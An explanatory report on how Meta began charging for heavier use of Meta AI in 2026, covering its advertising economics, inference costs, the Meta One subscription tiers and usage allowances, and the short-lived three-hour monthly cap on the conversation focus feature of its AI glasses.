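# Meta's charges for advanced AI features in 2026

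## How Meta made money before it charged for AI

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It also runs Meta AI, a general assistant that people can use for free in those apps, on the web and through the company's smart glasses. In 2026 Meta began charging for heavier use of its AI. It published its first prices in May. On 30 June it set a monthly limit on one feature of the glasses and offered more use of it to subscribers of Meta One Premium, a $19.99-a-month plan. It dropped the glasses charge in July and put its Meta One plans on sale worldwide in September. Facebook opened in 2004, and for most of the next two decades the company did not charge its users.

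### Advertising paid for almost everything

Meta gives its apps away and sells advertisers access to the people who use them. In the first quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $55.02 billion of its $56.31 billion in revenue (Meta, 2026). The remaining $1.29 billion, or 2.3%, consisted of $402 million from Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and glasses, and $885 million that Meta labels "other revenue". Advertising's share was similar in 2025, at $196.2 billion of $201.0 billion (Meta, 2026).

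Only some of that $885 million came from ordinary users. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li attributed the line's 74% growth mainly to subscriptions and to the fees businesses pay to message customers on WhatsApp. Meta's accounts don't separate the two, so consumer subscriptions were an unknown share of a line that made up 1.6% of revenue.

Advertising revenue depends on how many ads people see and the price of each ad. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta showed 19% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more per ad on average. Together these increases account for the 33% growth in advertising revenue that Meta reported (1.19 × 1.12 ≈ 1.33). Charging people to use the apps would reduce the number of ads seen, because fewer people would use them. About 3.56 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day in March. The quarter's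 advertising revenue comes to roughly $15 for each of them, or about $5 a month, though this worldwide average doesn't reflect large differences between countries.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, told the analysts that the company's formula had always been to build things that can reach billions of people and "focus on monetizing them once you get to scale". Meta AI already had more than a billion monthly users by October 2025, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). On that call, the analyst Mark Mahaney asked Zuckerberg whether he could see how the assistant would earn money. Zuckerberg talked about the quality of the next models and what they would do for engagement and advertisers, but he didn't give a price or a plan to set one.

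### Why heavy users of free AI cost so much

A company pays to train an AI model, then pays again each time somebody uses it, because every answer takes computing time on expensive chips. This second expense, called the inference cost, makes AI a poor fit for the way Meta has always given things away.

When someone scrolls to a short video on Instagram, Meta's systems choose a stored clip that another user uploaded and send out a copy. The extra view costs Meta almost nothing, and the viewer probably sees an ad a few clips later. If the same person asks Meta AI to make a new video, a model has to compute the whole clip, and it has to compute another whole clip if the person dislikes the result and asks again. Long reasoning tasks are also expensive to run, because a language model produces its working in small pieces, each of which takes another run of the model. A task with many pages of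 working can use hundreds of times the computing of a one-line reply.

Meta's average costs don't show how much one more generated video costs. Its cost of revenue, roughly the direct expense of delivering its services and products, was $10.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about three cents per daily user per day. That figure covers much besides AI, and it is averaged over 3.56 billion people, most of whom are scrolling rather than generating videos.

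The accounts give no cost for a single AI request either, so this example uses an invented figure of ten cents per generated video. A user who makes two videos a month would cost Meta 20 cents, a small fraction of the $5 or so it earns from advertising to that user each month. A user who makes ten a day would cost it $30 a month, about six times that income. The true cost may be well above or below ten cents, which would change how many videos a user could make before Meta lost money on them. The underlying problem would remain. Heavy use of a feed pays for itself because people see more ads the longer they scroll, but generating more videos adds to Meta's costs without necessarily showing the user more ads.

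Meta already limits its use of expensive AI models in advertising, the part of its business that earns the most. Li said in October 2025 that the company did not use its largest advertising models to pick ads live because their size would make that "too cost prohibitive". It used them to train the smaller models that do pick ads live. By April 2026 she was describing a newer system that sends a request to the more demanding models only when it calculates a higher chance that the person will buy something or otherwise do what the advertiser wants. Her statements were about ads and are only indirect evidence about Meta AI. But if Meta considers the cost of each run where a better prediction quickly brings in money, it has more reason to do so in a free assistant, where most requests lead to no sale.

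Chips were also scarce. Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that the apps and the ads business were running in a "compute-starved" state, and Li said she wished the company had more capacity. A chip generating a free video cannot also be improving the choice of ads, so the cost of the video includes the advertising income that Meta gives up. The shortage persisted into 2026, a year for which Meta planned capital expenditure of $125 billion to $145 billion. Demand was growing too. By October 2025, people had made more than 20 billion images with Meta's tools, and image and video creation in the Meta AI app had risen more than tenfold since September, when Meta added Vibes, a feed of AI-made videos with tools for making more. After Meta moved the assistant to a new model, Muse Spark, in 2026, sessions per user rose by a double-digit percentage.

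Meta might still not need to charge. Inference gets cheaper as chips and models improve, and Zuckerberg lists "getting the costs down" alongside earning money as the way to make these products profitable. Light use may well stay cheap enough for ads to cover. The argument for charging concerns the heaviest users, and Zuckerberg was making it by April 2026. He said that people who wanted more out of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user over a long stretch, would pay "a lot of money to have premium or high compute versions". Li also mentioned a premium offering and commissions on what agents help to sell.

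### What Meta already sold: subscriptions and glasses

Meta was already selling subscriptions to individuals on Facebook and Instagram before it charged for AI features. From November 2023, people in the European Union and some neighbouring countries could pay monthly to use the two apps without ads, an offer Meta later extended to Britain. Meta (2023) announced the older subscription, Meta Verified, on 19 February 2023, at $11.99 a month on the web and $14.99 through the iPhone and Android apps. The features were the same, and the $3 difference presumably covers the app stores' commission. Subscribers sent in a government identity document and got a verified badge, monitoring for accounts that impersonated them, help from a real person with common account problems, more prominence in search and recommendations, and a few extras such as exclusive stickers.

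The service started in Australia and New Zealand and reached the United States on 17 March 2023. By then, Meta had removed the promise of extra reach to gather more feedback. Britain, Canada and India followed in May and June, and Meta then began to extend the service to most other markets. Meta aimed it at creators, people who make a living or hope to make one from an audience. They paid for identity checks, support staff and visibility. The package included no AI allowance, and a subscriber who posted all day cost Meta little more than one who posted once a week, so a flat monthly fee suited the product well.

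Meta also sold hardware, which buyers paid for once. It develops AI glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group behind Ray-Ban and Oakley. They look much like ordinary glasses but have a camera, microphones and small speakers in the frame, and the wearer talks to Meta AI through them. The cheapest in mid-2026 were the Meta Glasses, which Meta launched that June from $299 (Meta, 2026). The latest Ray-Ban Meta glasses started at $379 (Carey, *Meta Unveils $299 AI Smart Glasses*). The first Oakley models cost $399 to $499 (Fortune, 2025), and a Ray-Ban style for prescription wearers started at $499 on Meta's site. The most expensive was the Meta Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in the lens and started at $799, including a wristband that controls it.

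Meta sold its glasses on both their existing features and the promise of later updates. The product page for the Meta Glasses describes them as a way to take photos and video, listen to music, make calls and use Meta AI, all hands-free. When the second generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses came out in September 2025, Meta told customers that the glasses "continue to get better and more capable over time" through regular updates. One example was conversation focus, which makes the voice of the person in front of the wearer louder. Meta (2025) promised it as a software update for glasses already on sale. In April 2026, Zuckerberg similarly told investors that all the glasses were built to take Meta's newest AI models and features easily.

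This deal is attractive for the buyer but awkward for the seller. A $299 pair of glasses worn for three years brings in about $8.30 a month, which has to cover manufacturing and the shares taken by the shop and the eyewear partner. Each question that Meta AI answers on the company's servers adds a small inference cost, and each new feature gives wearers a reason to ask more. The number of people using the glasses daily tripled in the year to April 2026. Reality Labs lost $4.0 billion on revenue of $402 million in the first quarter of 2026, but that loss also covers virtual-reality headsets and long-range research, and it would be wrong to attribute much of it to questions asked through the glasses.

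### The subscription tests of January to March 2026

Meta took its first public step towards charging for AI features in its main apps on 26 January 2026. That day it confirmed to the news site TechCrunch that it would test paid subscriptions on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, according to Lacsina (2026) in *Meta to test premium subscriptions on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp*. Meta gave no prices and, as Vice's *Would You Pay to Use Facebook, Instagram, and WhatsApp?* pointed out, issued no press release.

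Meta planned to keep its core services free and give subscribers special features, more control over how they share, and more AI. Storyboard18 reported that each app would have its own paid features and that Meta planned to try several bundles without committing to one. The BBC's *Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp to trial premium subscription* mentioned two AI products, Vibes video generation and Manus. Manus is a Singapore company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, and Meta had bought it in December 2025 for a reported $2 billion. Meta intended to build Manus into its own subscriptions and keep selling it separately to businesses.

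Both products cost more to run when people use them heavily, which fits the explanation that Meta charges because of inference costs. But Meta did not give that explanation in January, and there was a simpler one. Meta got almost 98% of its revenue from advertising, so it had reason to want other income, whatever its chips cost. Nusca (2026), in *With subscription plans, Meta finally moves to diversify its revenue*, later attributed the move to pressure from investors, who saw the enormous spending on AI and wanted revenue growth to go with it. Meta had also been testing limits unrelated to AI. In 2025, some Facebook users in Britain and the United States got notices that they could post only a certain number of links unless they subscribed. Meta called it a limited test of whether subscribers valued being able to post more links. Posting a link takes almost no computing, so computing costs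 can't have been the reason for that limit.

The first trial after the January statement was also of the cheap kind. At the end of March, users in Mexico, Japan and the Philippines began to see offers for a subscription called Instagram Plus, which Meta confirmed it was testing in "a few countries". Bloomberg's *Instagram Testing New Premium Subscription Offering* (2026) described it as part of an effort to build reliable revenue outside advertising. Most of the benefits concerned Stories, the posts that vanish after 24 hours. According to Engadget's *Meta is testing an Instagram Plus subscription service with exclusive features*, subscribers could keep a Story up for another day, see information about who had rewatched it, sort followers into several audiences, and preview other people's Stories without appearing as a viewer. Engadget said the service closely resembled Snapchat+, a paid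 tier that the rival app Snapchat had launched in 2022 and that had gained millions of subscribers.

The price was 39 pesos a month in Mexico (about $2.15) and 65 pesos in the Philippines (about $1.07), after a free first month. Heise's *Meta tests "Instagram Plus" with new premium features* also lists a price of 319 yen for Japan. None of the listed features required video generation, and Meta could hardly have included much of it at a dollar or two a month. The paid uses of Meta AI that the company had suggested in January still had no price when the Instagram trial began.

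## The first prices for Meta AI, May and June 2026

Meta set prices for heavier use of Meta AI on 27 May 2026, when Naomi Gleit, its head of product, announced seven subscription plans in a video on Instagram. Her official Meta profile lists "new revenue bets" among her responsibilities. Three of the plans were cheap subscriptions to single apps, which Meta began selling worldwide. Two were for creators and businesses. The other two offered more use of Meta AI for $7.99 and $19.99 a month, and Meta planned only to test them in three countries.

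### What Meta launched and what it only tested

| Plan | Price per month | Status after 27 May 2026 | What it offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram Plus | $3.99 | Worldwide rollout over the following weeks | Story tools, profile customisation |
| Facebook Plus | $3.99 | Worldwide rollout over the following weeks | Story tools, animated reactions |
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | Worldwide rollout over the following weeks | Themes, ringtones, stickers, more pinned chats |
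| Meta One Plus | $7.99 | Test in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia | More use of Meta AI, plus the three plans above |
| Meta One Premium | $19.99 | Test in the same three countries | The same, with a larger AI allowance |
| Meta One Essential | $14.99 | Test in Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh | Verified badge, protection against impersonators |
| Meta One Advanced | $49.99 | Test in the same four countries | Essential, plus higher search ranking and human support |

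"We're starting to roll out Facebook Plus, Instagram Plus, WhatsApp Plus," Gleit said in the video, according to Fox Business' *Meta rolls out paid subscription plans for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp*. Instagram Plus kept the Story tools from the March trial and also let subscribers spotlight one Story a week to get it more views. The Decoder's *Meta One* calls the Plus plans' perks mostly cosmetic, which seems fair. None of the benefits Meta listed for the plans uses AI to generate anything.

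Reports disagree slightly about when the AI test began. Tolomia's *Meta launches paid tiers for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp* (2026) and The Decoder put the start in June, while Bloomberg's report, published in Malaysia by The Star as *Meta to sell AI chatbot subscriptions to offset spending* (2026), describes the AI subscription as already rolling out in the three countries. June is probably right. Meta seems to have gone ahead with the test, because BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money*, a buyer's guide from the weeks after the announcement, treats it as under way. Someone in New York could therefore get Instagram Plus once the rollout reached them, but could not yet pay for more access to Meta AI.

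The plans for creators and businesses mostly extended Meta Verified, which Meta continued to sell alongside them for the time being. Advanced subscribers also got a prominent "Follow" button and detailed figures on their competitors. The $49.99 plan came with human support, which small businesses had long complained was hard to get when something went wrong with their pages.

Meta One was the new umbrella brand. Gleit said the company eventually saw it as "the one place that brings our subscriptions together", and she promised more benefits for owners of Meta's AI glasses in the following weeks. The names were confusing from the start because Meta One Plus was an AI plan, while Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus were not. Meta later renamed the $7.99 plan Meta One Core, which misled at least one reporter. *Meta adds new AI subscription packages* (Hutchinson, 2026) presented Core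 in August as a new middle option for people who didn't want to pay for Premium, although Meta had announced an option at that price in May.

### The AI plan cost less than the app plans inside it

Both AI plans included all three Plus plans, which cost $10.97 a month if bought separately ($3.99 each for Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus, and $2.99 for WhatsApp Plus). Meta One Plus cost $7.99, which was $2.98 less than the three together, and it also came with a larger AI allowance. It cost one cent more than buying just Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus.

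These are the US dollar prices from the announcement. Helen Ma, Meta's head of subscriptions, told Bloomberg that app prices would vary by market, so they may have differed in Guatemala or Bolivia. She also said that Meta would sell the app plans as a bundle, presumably at a discount. If local prices were close to the announced ones, a heavy Instagram user had a reason to buy Meta One Plus even without any interest in AI. The test is therefore hard to use as a measure of demand for AI, because a count of Meta One Plus subscribers would mix people who had run out of free videos with people who wanted custom icons and a cheaper bundle.

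Premium cost two and a half times as much as Meta One Plus and came with the same app extras, so the additional $12 a month bought AI usage and little else. Sources disagree about whether Premium also added AI features. BGR lists a deep thinking mode among its additions, and Android Central's *Meta unveils app subscriptions* also links the thinking mode to Premium. A Meta spokesperson told Bloomberg that both plans had the same features and that Premium gave more of them. The spokesperson's account is the better one because Meta's own help page says much the same, as does MediaPost's *Meta Eyes New Subscription Ecosystem For Social, AI, Creators, Business*.

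### How the AI allowance worked

Meta sold a larger usage allowance, not access to a feature that free users lacked. A usage allowance is the amount of a feature that someone can use in a given period before having to wait or pay. Meta set out the rules on a help page about managing AI usage, in a version from about July 2026, when Meta One was still in limited testing.

The allowance covered making and editing images and videos with Meta's more advanced models, in Meta AI and in apps such as Facebook, Messenger and Instagram. It also covered Thinking mode, in which the model works through a hard question at length before answering. This mode was available only in the Meta AI app and on its website. The page lists no limit on ordinary questions to the assistant.

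Free users had a daily limit. When they reached it, they could wait for it to refresh or subscribe. Subscribers instead had a larger allowance for the whole billing cycle, which lasted a month and began on the date of purchase. Unused allowance did not roll over to the next cycle. Subscribers could not sell their allowance, give it away or move it to another account.

Each person had one allowance, shared across the profiles they had linked, such as a Facebook and an Instagram profile. Users linked profiles in Accounts Center, the settings page where Meta connects a user's accounts. A subscriber who cancelled could use what was left of the allowance until the cycle ended.

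Meta has not published the size of these limits. It declined to give Bloomberg the figures, saying only that Premium offered meaningfully more than the lower tier. The following example therefore uses invented numbers: one free video a day, and 80 videos a month for a Meta One Plus subscriber.

Suppose a free user in Singapore makes a video on the morning of 12 June and wants another, but has reached the daily limit. The user has to wait until the next refresh, about a day at most. A second user bought Meta One Plus on 5 June and has made ten videos a day since, using up the allowance of 80 on 12 June. The allowance refreshes with the next billing cycle on 5 July, so the paying user waits 23 days.

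The subscriber still gets more videos over the whole cycle, 80 against a maximum of 30 for the free user, and could make them when the project needed them, which a daily limit would not have allowed. But from 13 June to 4 July the free user can make another 22 videos while the subscriber can make none. This follows from a literal reading of the help page, which gives waiting for the next cycle as the only remedy for a used-up paid allowance. In practice, Meta may have let such subscribers fall back on the free daily limit, which would have left them no worse off than free users. A Meta One Plus subscriber could presumably also have upgraded to Premium, but a Premium subscriber had no higher plan, and Meta listed no way to buy a small amount of extra usage.

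The wait depends on when the allowance runs out. If the same subscriber had used the last video on 3 July, the wait would have been two days. Someone who spread the videos over the month, at two or three a day, would hardly have noticed the limit.

To always offer more than free use, a subscription needs a monthly allowance of more than about thirty times the free daily limit. Otherwise, someone who used the full free limit every day could get at least as much. Meta said its paid plans offered more than free use, which was probably true, but customers couldn't check how much more they were getting for $7.99 because they knew neither the monthly allowance nor the free daily limit.

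Meta hasn't explained why it uses a different period for each group, but the reasons are easy to guess. A daily limit stops a free user from running up a large computing bill in one sitting, and it repeatedly puts the offer of a subscription in front of the heaviest users. A monthly allowance gives subscribers more freedom while capping what each of them can cost Meta between payments. If a video cost ten cents to make, the invented figure used earlier for the cost of free AI, 80 videos would cost Meta $8, almost exactly the price of the plan before the app store takes its commission. Most subscribers would use less than the full allowance, and the unused part doesn't roll over.

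Meta was still changing the terms. Its later page for Meta One Core describes a monthly allowance and gives image and video generation as the example. Neither that page nor the matching one for Premium mentions Thinking mode. Both lists begin with "such as", so the plans may still have included Thinking mode, but Meta had stopped advertising it on those pages.

### Meta's reasons, and Helen Ma on selling agents

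Meta presented the AI plans as being for its heaviest users. Its spokesperson said that the $7.99 tier was for people who often made images and videos with Meta AI or relied on it for extended reasoning. Gleit said the Meta One tests were for people "who want to unlock more from our apps and AI glasses". Everyone else could keep using Meta AI for free, up to the limit.

Bloomberg's reporters wrote that subscriptions would help pay for Meta's AI investments, but Meta did not say so in its announcement. Still, the company chose to limit the uses that need the most computing. This is better evidence that inference costs mattered than anything Meta disclosed in January, when it did not specify what it would limit. The Plus plans, which include ringtones and icons, fit Meta's other motive, which was to earn income outside advertising.

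Ma told Bloomberg that Meta planned to offer the app subscriptions worldwide and hoped to eventually sell access to AI agents alongside them. She gave no date or price for the agents, but her comment fits what Zuckerberg had told investors a month earlier. On the April earnings call, he said the aim was to deliver agents that understand a person's goals, not just an assistant (Meta, 2026).

Meta charged businesses first. On 3 June it began charging some of them for an agent that chats with their customers, Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Sells AI Agent for Businesses in Push to Monetize Service* (2026) reported. The same day, The Information reported that Meta was considering charging up to $200 a month for a planned consumer agent, ten times the price of Premium.

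### How investors and commentators reacted

Meta's shares were slightly down on 27 May before rising more than 3% on the news, though they were still down about 4% for the year. Three small test markets could not have justified the rise by themselves. Investors had disliked it when Meta raised its planned 2026 capital expenditure by $10 billion in April, and they probably welcomed any sign that AI could bring in money directly. Nusca called the subscriptions "a daring but necessary move". The timing was awkward because Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs the week before.

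The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time* estimated what the plans might earn. If 5% of Meta AI's roughly one billion monthly users paid $7.99 a month, Meta would take in about $4.8 billion a year, and at $19.99 about $12 billion. The article admits that the 5% is a guess. It is an optimistic one, since it means 50 million subscribers, more than three times the roughly 15 million that OpenAI had reportedly signed up for ChatGPT Plus in over three years. The article also notes that people use Meta AI inside apps they think of as free, which may make them less willing to pay.

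Analysts at the bank Truist were more optimistic. In June they estimated that Meta's subscriptions could bring in $20 billion in 2030 from 360 million subscribers, according to Asianet Newsable. That works out to about $4.60 a month per subscriber, which is much closer to the price of Instagram Plus than to the price of either AI plan, so even this forecast seems to rely mainly on cheap subscriptions. Meta's shares rose only 0.2% in overnight trading.

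Premium cost almost the same as ChatGPT Plus and Google AI Pro, the best-known paid plans of OpenAI and Google. Like them, it provided more computing, longer reasoning, and more images and videos. But Meta did not disclose its limits, so buyers had little basis for judging which company offered more for $20.

Writers who looked at the plans as customers were less enthusiastic than the investors. BGR thought that the Plus plans could suit small creators but that most people should skip all the plans. It also worried that if Meta gives businesses on the $49.99 plan better placement in people's feeds, it might show other businesses' posts to fewer people, though BGR had no evidence that Meta would do so. Android Central found that the comments under Gleit's post were divided, with creators among those who liked the idea.

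The AI plans were for users who kept hitting a daily limit, but a more basic difficulty may have been that most American internet users had never tried Meta AI. Nine in ten had heard of it and only 28.3% had tried it, according to a survey figure in EMARKETER's *Meta AI's paid tiers test whether ubiquity can translate into adoption*, which appeared after Meta had renamed the cheaper plan. By then, Meta AI was built into apps that most of them already used.

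## The glasses charge of 30 June 2026

When Naomi Gleit announced the Meta One plans in May, she promised more benefits for owners of Meta's AI glasses in the following weeks. These came at the end of June, when Meta also capped free use of conversation focus, the feature that amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is facing, at three hours a month. Subscribers to Meta One Premium would get 15 hours. The plan and its price of $19.99 a month dated from May, but its connection with the glasses was new. Before the cap, all the built-in software on the glasses had been free, as UploadVR's *Subscription Now Required For Longer Access To Some Meta Glasses Features* pointed out.

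### How Meta announced it

The news came out in three short texts within about a week. In late June, a Meta employee named David Woodland posted a list of the company's latest AI features on X. *Meta will charge for access to advanced AI features* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes a note at the bottom of the list offering Premium subscribers "expanded access to conversation focus and premium device support". Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) for version 26 of the glasses' software, dated 29 June, contain almost the same sentence.

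Neither text mentioned a limit. An owner who read them would probably have thought the offer was a bonus, although it's hard to see what "expanded access" could add for people who could already use the feature as long as they liked. Meta gave the limits only on a help page, which Hutchinson dates to 30 June. The Verge reported them first, according to *Meta now wants you to pay for this smart glasses feature* (Sood, 2026). Several other outlets followed on 1 July. Meta stood by the page when The Verge asked about it, saying that most people use conversation focus for far less than three hours a month and that the subscription was for power users.

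Reports disagree about whether the limit Meta announced was already in force. Engadget's *Meta puts rate limits on its smart glasses' Conversation Focus feature* treated it as already in place, while The Verge's *Meta is adding ridiculous ‘rate limits’ and a soft paywall* said it would apply "soon". Digital Trends' *Meta will now charge you for the best AI feature* put the start in July, which fits a free allowance that refreshes each calendar month. Meta had paused the charge by 25 July, according to Chen (2026) in *Meta walks back limits for its smart glasses' Conversation Focus feature*. Bode (2026), in *Meta Backs Off Sloppy Gambit To Nickel-And-Dime AI Glasses Customers*, quotes a company statement calling it a "subscription test". It's unclear how many owners reached the limit or whether anyone paid to exceed it.

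### Three free hours a month, or 15 with Premium

| | Without a subscription | With Meta One Premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per month | Free | $19.99 |
| Conversation focus per month | 3 hours | 15 hours |
| Average per day | 6 minutes | 30 minutes |
| When the hours refresh | Each calendar month | Each billing cycle |
| Unused hours | Lost | Lost |

Meta wrote on its help page that "No subscription is required to use AI glasses," according to Thurrott's *Meta Introduces Monthly Usage Limit for an Accessibility Feature*. This was true, since an owner who had used up the three hours lost only conversation focus until the next month and could still take photos, play music, make calls and ask Meta AI questions. Meta also wrote that owners got free monthly usage "for certain features", but it named only conversation focus, and the plural left room for limits on other features.

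These terms were clearer than those for the AI usage allowance, because glasses owners could see how many hours $19.99 would buy. But the free limit was stricter than the daily one in Meta AI, because it reset only once a month. Someone who wore the glasses through two 90-minute dinners on 3 and 4 July would have used up the month's three hours and had to subscribe or wait until 1 August.

Only Premium came with more hours. The $7.99 plan added nothing for the glasses, so an owner who wanted more hours of help with hearing in restaurants also had to pay for a larger allowance of AI videos. Meta offered no more than 15 hours a month, though someone who used the feature for an hour's lunch in a noisy canteen every working day would need about 22.

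Many owners may not have been able to buy Premium yet. With version 26, Meta planned to move conversation focus out of early testing and release it gradually in 21 countries, including the United States, Britain, India and Japan. None of Meta's three test markets for Premium is among the 21. Meta wrote that it was "gradually rolling out" Meta One, and it presumably intended to sell Premium wherever conversation focus was available, but the release notes give no dates. Until Premium reached their country, owners who used up their three hours could only wait.

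The wider release also meant that the limit affected two groups of owners differently. Early testers in the United States and Canada had used conversation focus without a cap since the winter and stood to lose that unlimited use. Owners in the other 19 countries were getting the feature for the first time with the cap already in place, although Meta had led them to expect it without one.

### Meta did not explain "premium device support"

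The other benefit for glasses owners was "premium device support". Woodland's post and the release notes mention it without explanation. The help page passage quoted in 9to5Google's *Meta slaps a premium subscription on an existing smart glasses feature* adds only that the support is for the subscriber's AI glasses. Meta never said whether this meant faster replies, a human adviser, quicker repairs or something else.

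The most likely meaning is faster access to support staff, because Meta already sold that kind of help in Meta Verified and the $49.99 business plan. Insurance against damage is less likely, because Meta sold that separately to American buyers as Warranty Plus, a service contract that covers accidental damage, cosmetic problems and malfunctions beyond the standard warranty.

Meta later published a page about the Premium plan that lists the app extras and the larger AI allowance, but not device support or conversation focus. The list can vary by customer, so the omission doesn't prove that Meta dropped the support. But it does mean a buyer in June couldn't tell what that support was worth, and the extra hours are the only part of the glasses offer that anyone can price.

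### How conversation focus works

Conversation focus makes the voice of the person in front of the wearer louder, for example across the table in a crowded restaurant. Microphones on the glasses pick up sound from all around, a processor in the frame isolates what comes from straight ahead, and small speakers in the arms play it into the wearer's ears. *AI Glasses v21 Software Update*, a post by Jaloza on Meta's site, names the techniques as "beamforming" and "real-time spatial processing".

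Beamforming makes a group of microphones sensitive to one direction by comparing when a sound reaches each of them. A voice from straight ahead reaches microphones on the left and right of the frame at the same moment. When the processor adds the two signals, their peaks and troughs line up, so the voice comes out twice as strong. A sound from the side reaches one microphone first, so its peaks and troughs don't line up, and it gains less or even disappears.

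If the two microphones are 14 centimetres apart, about the width of a pair of glasses, a noise from directly to the left reaches the right-hand microphone about 0.4 milliseconds after it reaches the left-hand one. This is because sound travels at about 343 metres a second (0.14 ÷ 343 ≈ 0.0004 seconds). For a tone of about 1,200 hertz, which is within the range of speech, that delay is half a cycle, so one microphone picks up a peak as the other picks up a trough, and the two signals cancel out.

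Other tones cancel only partly, and a tone of twice that pitch doesn't cancel at all. Two microphones side by side also can't distinguish front from back, because a voice from directly behind the wearer reaches both at once. A practical system therefore needs microphones at several points along the frame and must process high and low tones differently. Meta's public descriptions don't give this much detail, so the example shows only the principle, not the design of its glasses.

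The speakers are "open-ear", meaning they sit beside the ear without plugging it, so the wearer still hears the whole room, with the amplified voice on top. The glasses can keep noise out of the signal they play, but they don't reduce the noise that reaches the ear directly. Sood was therefore slightly wrong to write that the feature turns down background noise, as was Wareable, which described it in much the same way. In its December announcement, Meta (2025) said only that the voice would sound "slightly louder", which would help users tell it apart from the noise.

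Wearers start the feature with a voice command, in the Meta AI app or by holding a finger on the touchpad, and swipe along the right arm of the glasses to change the volume. They can choose a standard setting or a boosted one, which makes speech sharper in louder places. The feature stops when the wearer takes off the glasses and folds them. It pauses when the wearer taps or when something else needs the microphones, such as a phone call or a video recording. If Meta didn't count paused time, someone with three hours a month would have had a reason to tap whenever the conversation lapsed.

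A version of Meta's *How to use conversation focus on AI glasses* from after the July pause also describes the feature's limits. It works best when the wearer looks straight at a speaker no more than six feet (about 1.8 metres) away. It isn't meant for whispers or extremely loud places, although Meta's December announcement had suggested trying it at a DJ set. Meta says the feature is not a hearing aid and was designed for people with normal hearing, but several reports on the charge called it an accessibility feature.

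### From a free update to a limited one

According to UploadVR, conversation focus came out of more than six years of Meta research into what the company called "perceptual superpowers". Meta announced it in September 2025 at Connect, its yearly event for new devices. Meta (2025) promised it as an update for existing Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta HSTN glasses and mentioned no fee.

The first users got the feature through Early Access, a programme in which owners sign up to try new software before its general release. Meta announced in December 2025 that the rollout to early testers in the United States and Canada was starting that day. UploadVR puts it in January, and Meta's release notes first list the feature on 3 February 2026. December is the best date for the start, but Meta releases updates gradually, so many testers may well have had to wait until the new year. Next Reality's *Meta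 Smart Glasses Paywall* says owners received the feature in September, but Meta only announced it then.

Velasco noted in *Meta Smart Glasses Face Backlash Over New Rate Limits And $20 Paywall* that there was no cap or charge in December. The plan for a general release and the three-hour limit came within days of each other, after about six months of testing. Meta may always have meant to charge after the tests, but it had not told the testers so in either of its announcements.

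### The Verge's offline test

Conversation focus still worked when The Verge tried it again with mobile data turned off, Digital Trends reported. This matches Meta's description of the feature at launch as using on-device processing, which means the glasses do the computing themselves and don't need Meta's servers.

Building it that way makes good technical sense. The wearer hears the other person twice, once through the air and once through the speakers. If the speaker sound arrives more than a few hundredths of a second late, it starts to sound like an echo. Sending the sound through a phone to a data centre and back would often take longer than that, so a version that ran on Meta's servers would probably have been unpleasant to use.

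Because conversation focus runs on the glasses, an hour of use also costs Meta almost nothing. The buyer has already paid for the processor, and the battery in the frame supplies the power. Inference cost can explain the limits on AI videos but hardly the limit on conversation focus. Meta does pay to develop and update the software, but that expense is the same whether an owner uses it for three hours a month or 30.

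Meta called the cap a "rate limit", which usually means a limit on how often someone may use a shared server. Digital Trends noted that the company hadn't said whether conversation focus uses its infrastructure in some less obvious way. It might, for example, when a wearer starts the feature by voice command or when Meta records how many minutes an account has used. Either would take very little computing compared with hours of sound processing.

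The rest of the June update makes inference cost an even less convincing explanation. Version 26 also brought the Muse Spark model to the assistant on the glasses, and Wareable lists it among the free additions. Meta therefore left the improved assistant free, though every use costs the company money, and limited a feature that costs it almost nothing.

### What the extra hours cost

Premium added 12 hours of conversation focus a month to the three that every owner got. For someone who bought it only for that feature and used every minute, each extra hour cost about $1.67 ($19.99 ÷ 12). An owner who needed only five hours a month would pay $19.99 for two extra hours, or about $10 each.

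The extra hours were cheaper for anyone who would have bought the $7.99 plan anyway. They paid $12 more for Premium, or $1 for each extra hour, and also got a larger AI allowance. If Meta was right that most people used the feature for far less than three hours a month, most owners had no need to pay. Premium was poor value for people slightly over the limit, who had to buy 12 hours to get one or two.

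Users did not have to spread their monthly hours evenly across days. Three hours a month averages only six minutes a day, but it covered two long meals in noisy restaurants, and 15 hours covered ten. That might be enough for someone who eats out at weekends, but it would not last long for someone who works in a noisy office.

A year of Premium cost $239.88. For a new buyer, that was 63% of the price of the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta, which Notebookcheck's *Meta AI Glasses lock offline feature behind expensive subscription* listed at $379. The subscription would overtake the price of the glasses in the 19th month. News reports often compared the charge with glasses costing about $300, as in Tom's Guide's *I already paid $300 for Meta’s smart glasses*, which would make a year's subscription 80% of the price of the device. That comparison is less fair for a new buyer because the $299 pair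 on sale in mid-2026 was the new Meta Glasses line, and Meta says in its guide that conversation focus is not available on those.

An owner who kept Premium for three years would pay about $720, nearly twice the $379 price of the glasses. Even after app store commissions, Meta could bring in more from that owner's subscription than from the original purchase.

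## Objections to the glasses charge and its withdrawal

Critics attacked the glasses charge as soon as The Verge reported it, and Meta dropped it on 24 July 2026, 24 days after its help page set the limit. The critics said that conversation focus runs on the glasses themselves, that owners had already paid for them, and that the limit would hurt people who struggle to hear. The first objection, which concerns running costs, was the most common but is weaker than it looks. Meta found it harder to answer people who bought the glasses after it had advertised the feature.

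### Charging for a feature that costs nothing to run

Bode wrote that Meta was asking customers to pay more "for no technical reason". Android Central's *Meta paywalls an offline smart glasses feature you've already paid for* added that buyers had already paid for the sound-processing chip with the glasses. The site accepted charges for cloud AI, which is expensive to run, but opposed any others.

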